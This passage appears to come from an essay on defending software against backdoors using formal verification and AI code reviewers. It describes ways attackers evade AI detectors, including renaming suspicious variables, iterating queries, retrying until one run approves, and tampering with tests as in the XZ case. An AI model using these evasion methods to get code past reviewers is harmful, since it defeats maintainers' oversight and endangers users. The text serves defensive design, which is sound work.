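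Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the program. A specification of "no crash" covers the unchecked write in `save_score`, but a missing authorisation check usually doesn't cause a crash, so proving that no check is missing requires someone to write down who may do what. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

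Anthropic's proofs also apply only to 239 entry points, inputs below the size limit, and a model of Linux on RISC-V processors. Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers an entire Linux process running an x86 program, so the restriction to RISC-V may not last. Both projects work on compiled code, so their proofs don't depend on the compiler being correct.

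Attackers could target the tests and specifications. In the XZ case, Jia Tan persuaded OSS-Fuzz to stop testing a feature that the backdoor later used, and a proof based on the altered test would have had the same gap. A change to a test or specification therefore needs its own review by someone other than the code's author.

Formal verification can catch flaws that a model's review misses. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* (category.xyz) describes how formally verifying parts of the Monad blockchain revealed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked. This is a company's own account and concerns honest mistakes rather than attacks, but it supports running independent checks even when the model approves the code.

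### How much should the author see?

An honest developer needs to know which line caused a warning and why, but the same explanation can help an attacker. Sun and colleagues' renaming attack targets the variable that the detector identifies as suspicious, or the most frequent variable if it identifies none. In Alexopoulos and colleagues' tests, descriptions revised in response to the reviewer's objections were also far more reliable than new ones written without those objections.

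Unlimited queries involve a similar trade-off, because they let developers check each draft but also let attackers search for an edit that gets past the reviewer. A query limit stops some attacks much better than others. Mu and colleagues cite an average of over 2,000 queries per example for one renaming attack on a related task, so a limit of 100 would normally stop it. That limit wouldn't stop Alexopoulos and colleagues' attacker, who needed at most ten revisions, or a transfer attack, which needs one query. Limits don't help if the attacker can run a private copy of the reviewer.

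An attacker can also exploit chance by trying repeatedly. Suppose a detector misses a particular flaw in 25% of independent runs. If a project accepts a change after any one approval, an attacker with five tries gets through 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). The project can prevent this by keeping each warning open until someone resolves it, even if a later run approves the change. This makes more work for honest authors. With a 5% false positive rate and independent runs, about 23% of benign changes reviewed five times would get at least one false alarm.

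Explanations are less risky if resolving a warning requires evidence, not just a new verdict from the detector. For `save_score`, the reviewer could ask what limits `i`. An honest author can answer by adding the range check and a test that uses the index 12. Renaming the variable or rewriting the comment would not help an attacker. This works best for flaws that a test can trigger. For others, such as a missing authorisation check, a maintainer still has to judge the answer.

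A project can also run a second detector whose verdicts only the maintainers see. An outside contributor then can't use those verdicts to revise the code, and honest authors still get full explanations from the first detector. But the maintainers have to keep the second detector's configuration private, which is difficult in a project that does everything else in public, and an insider may know it anyway.
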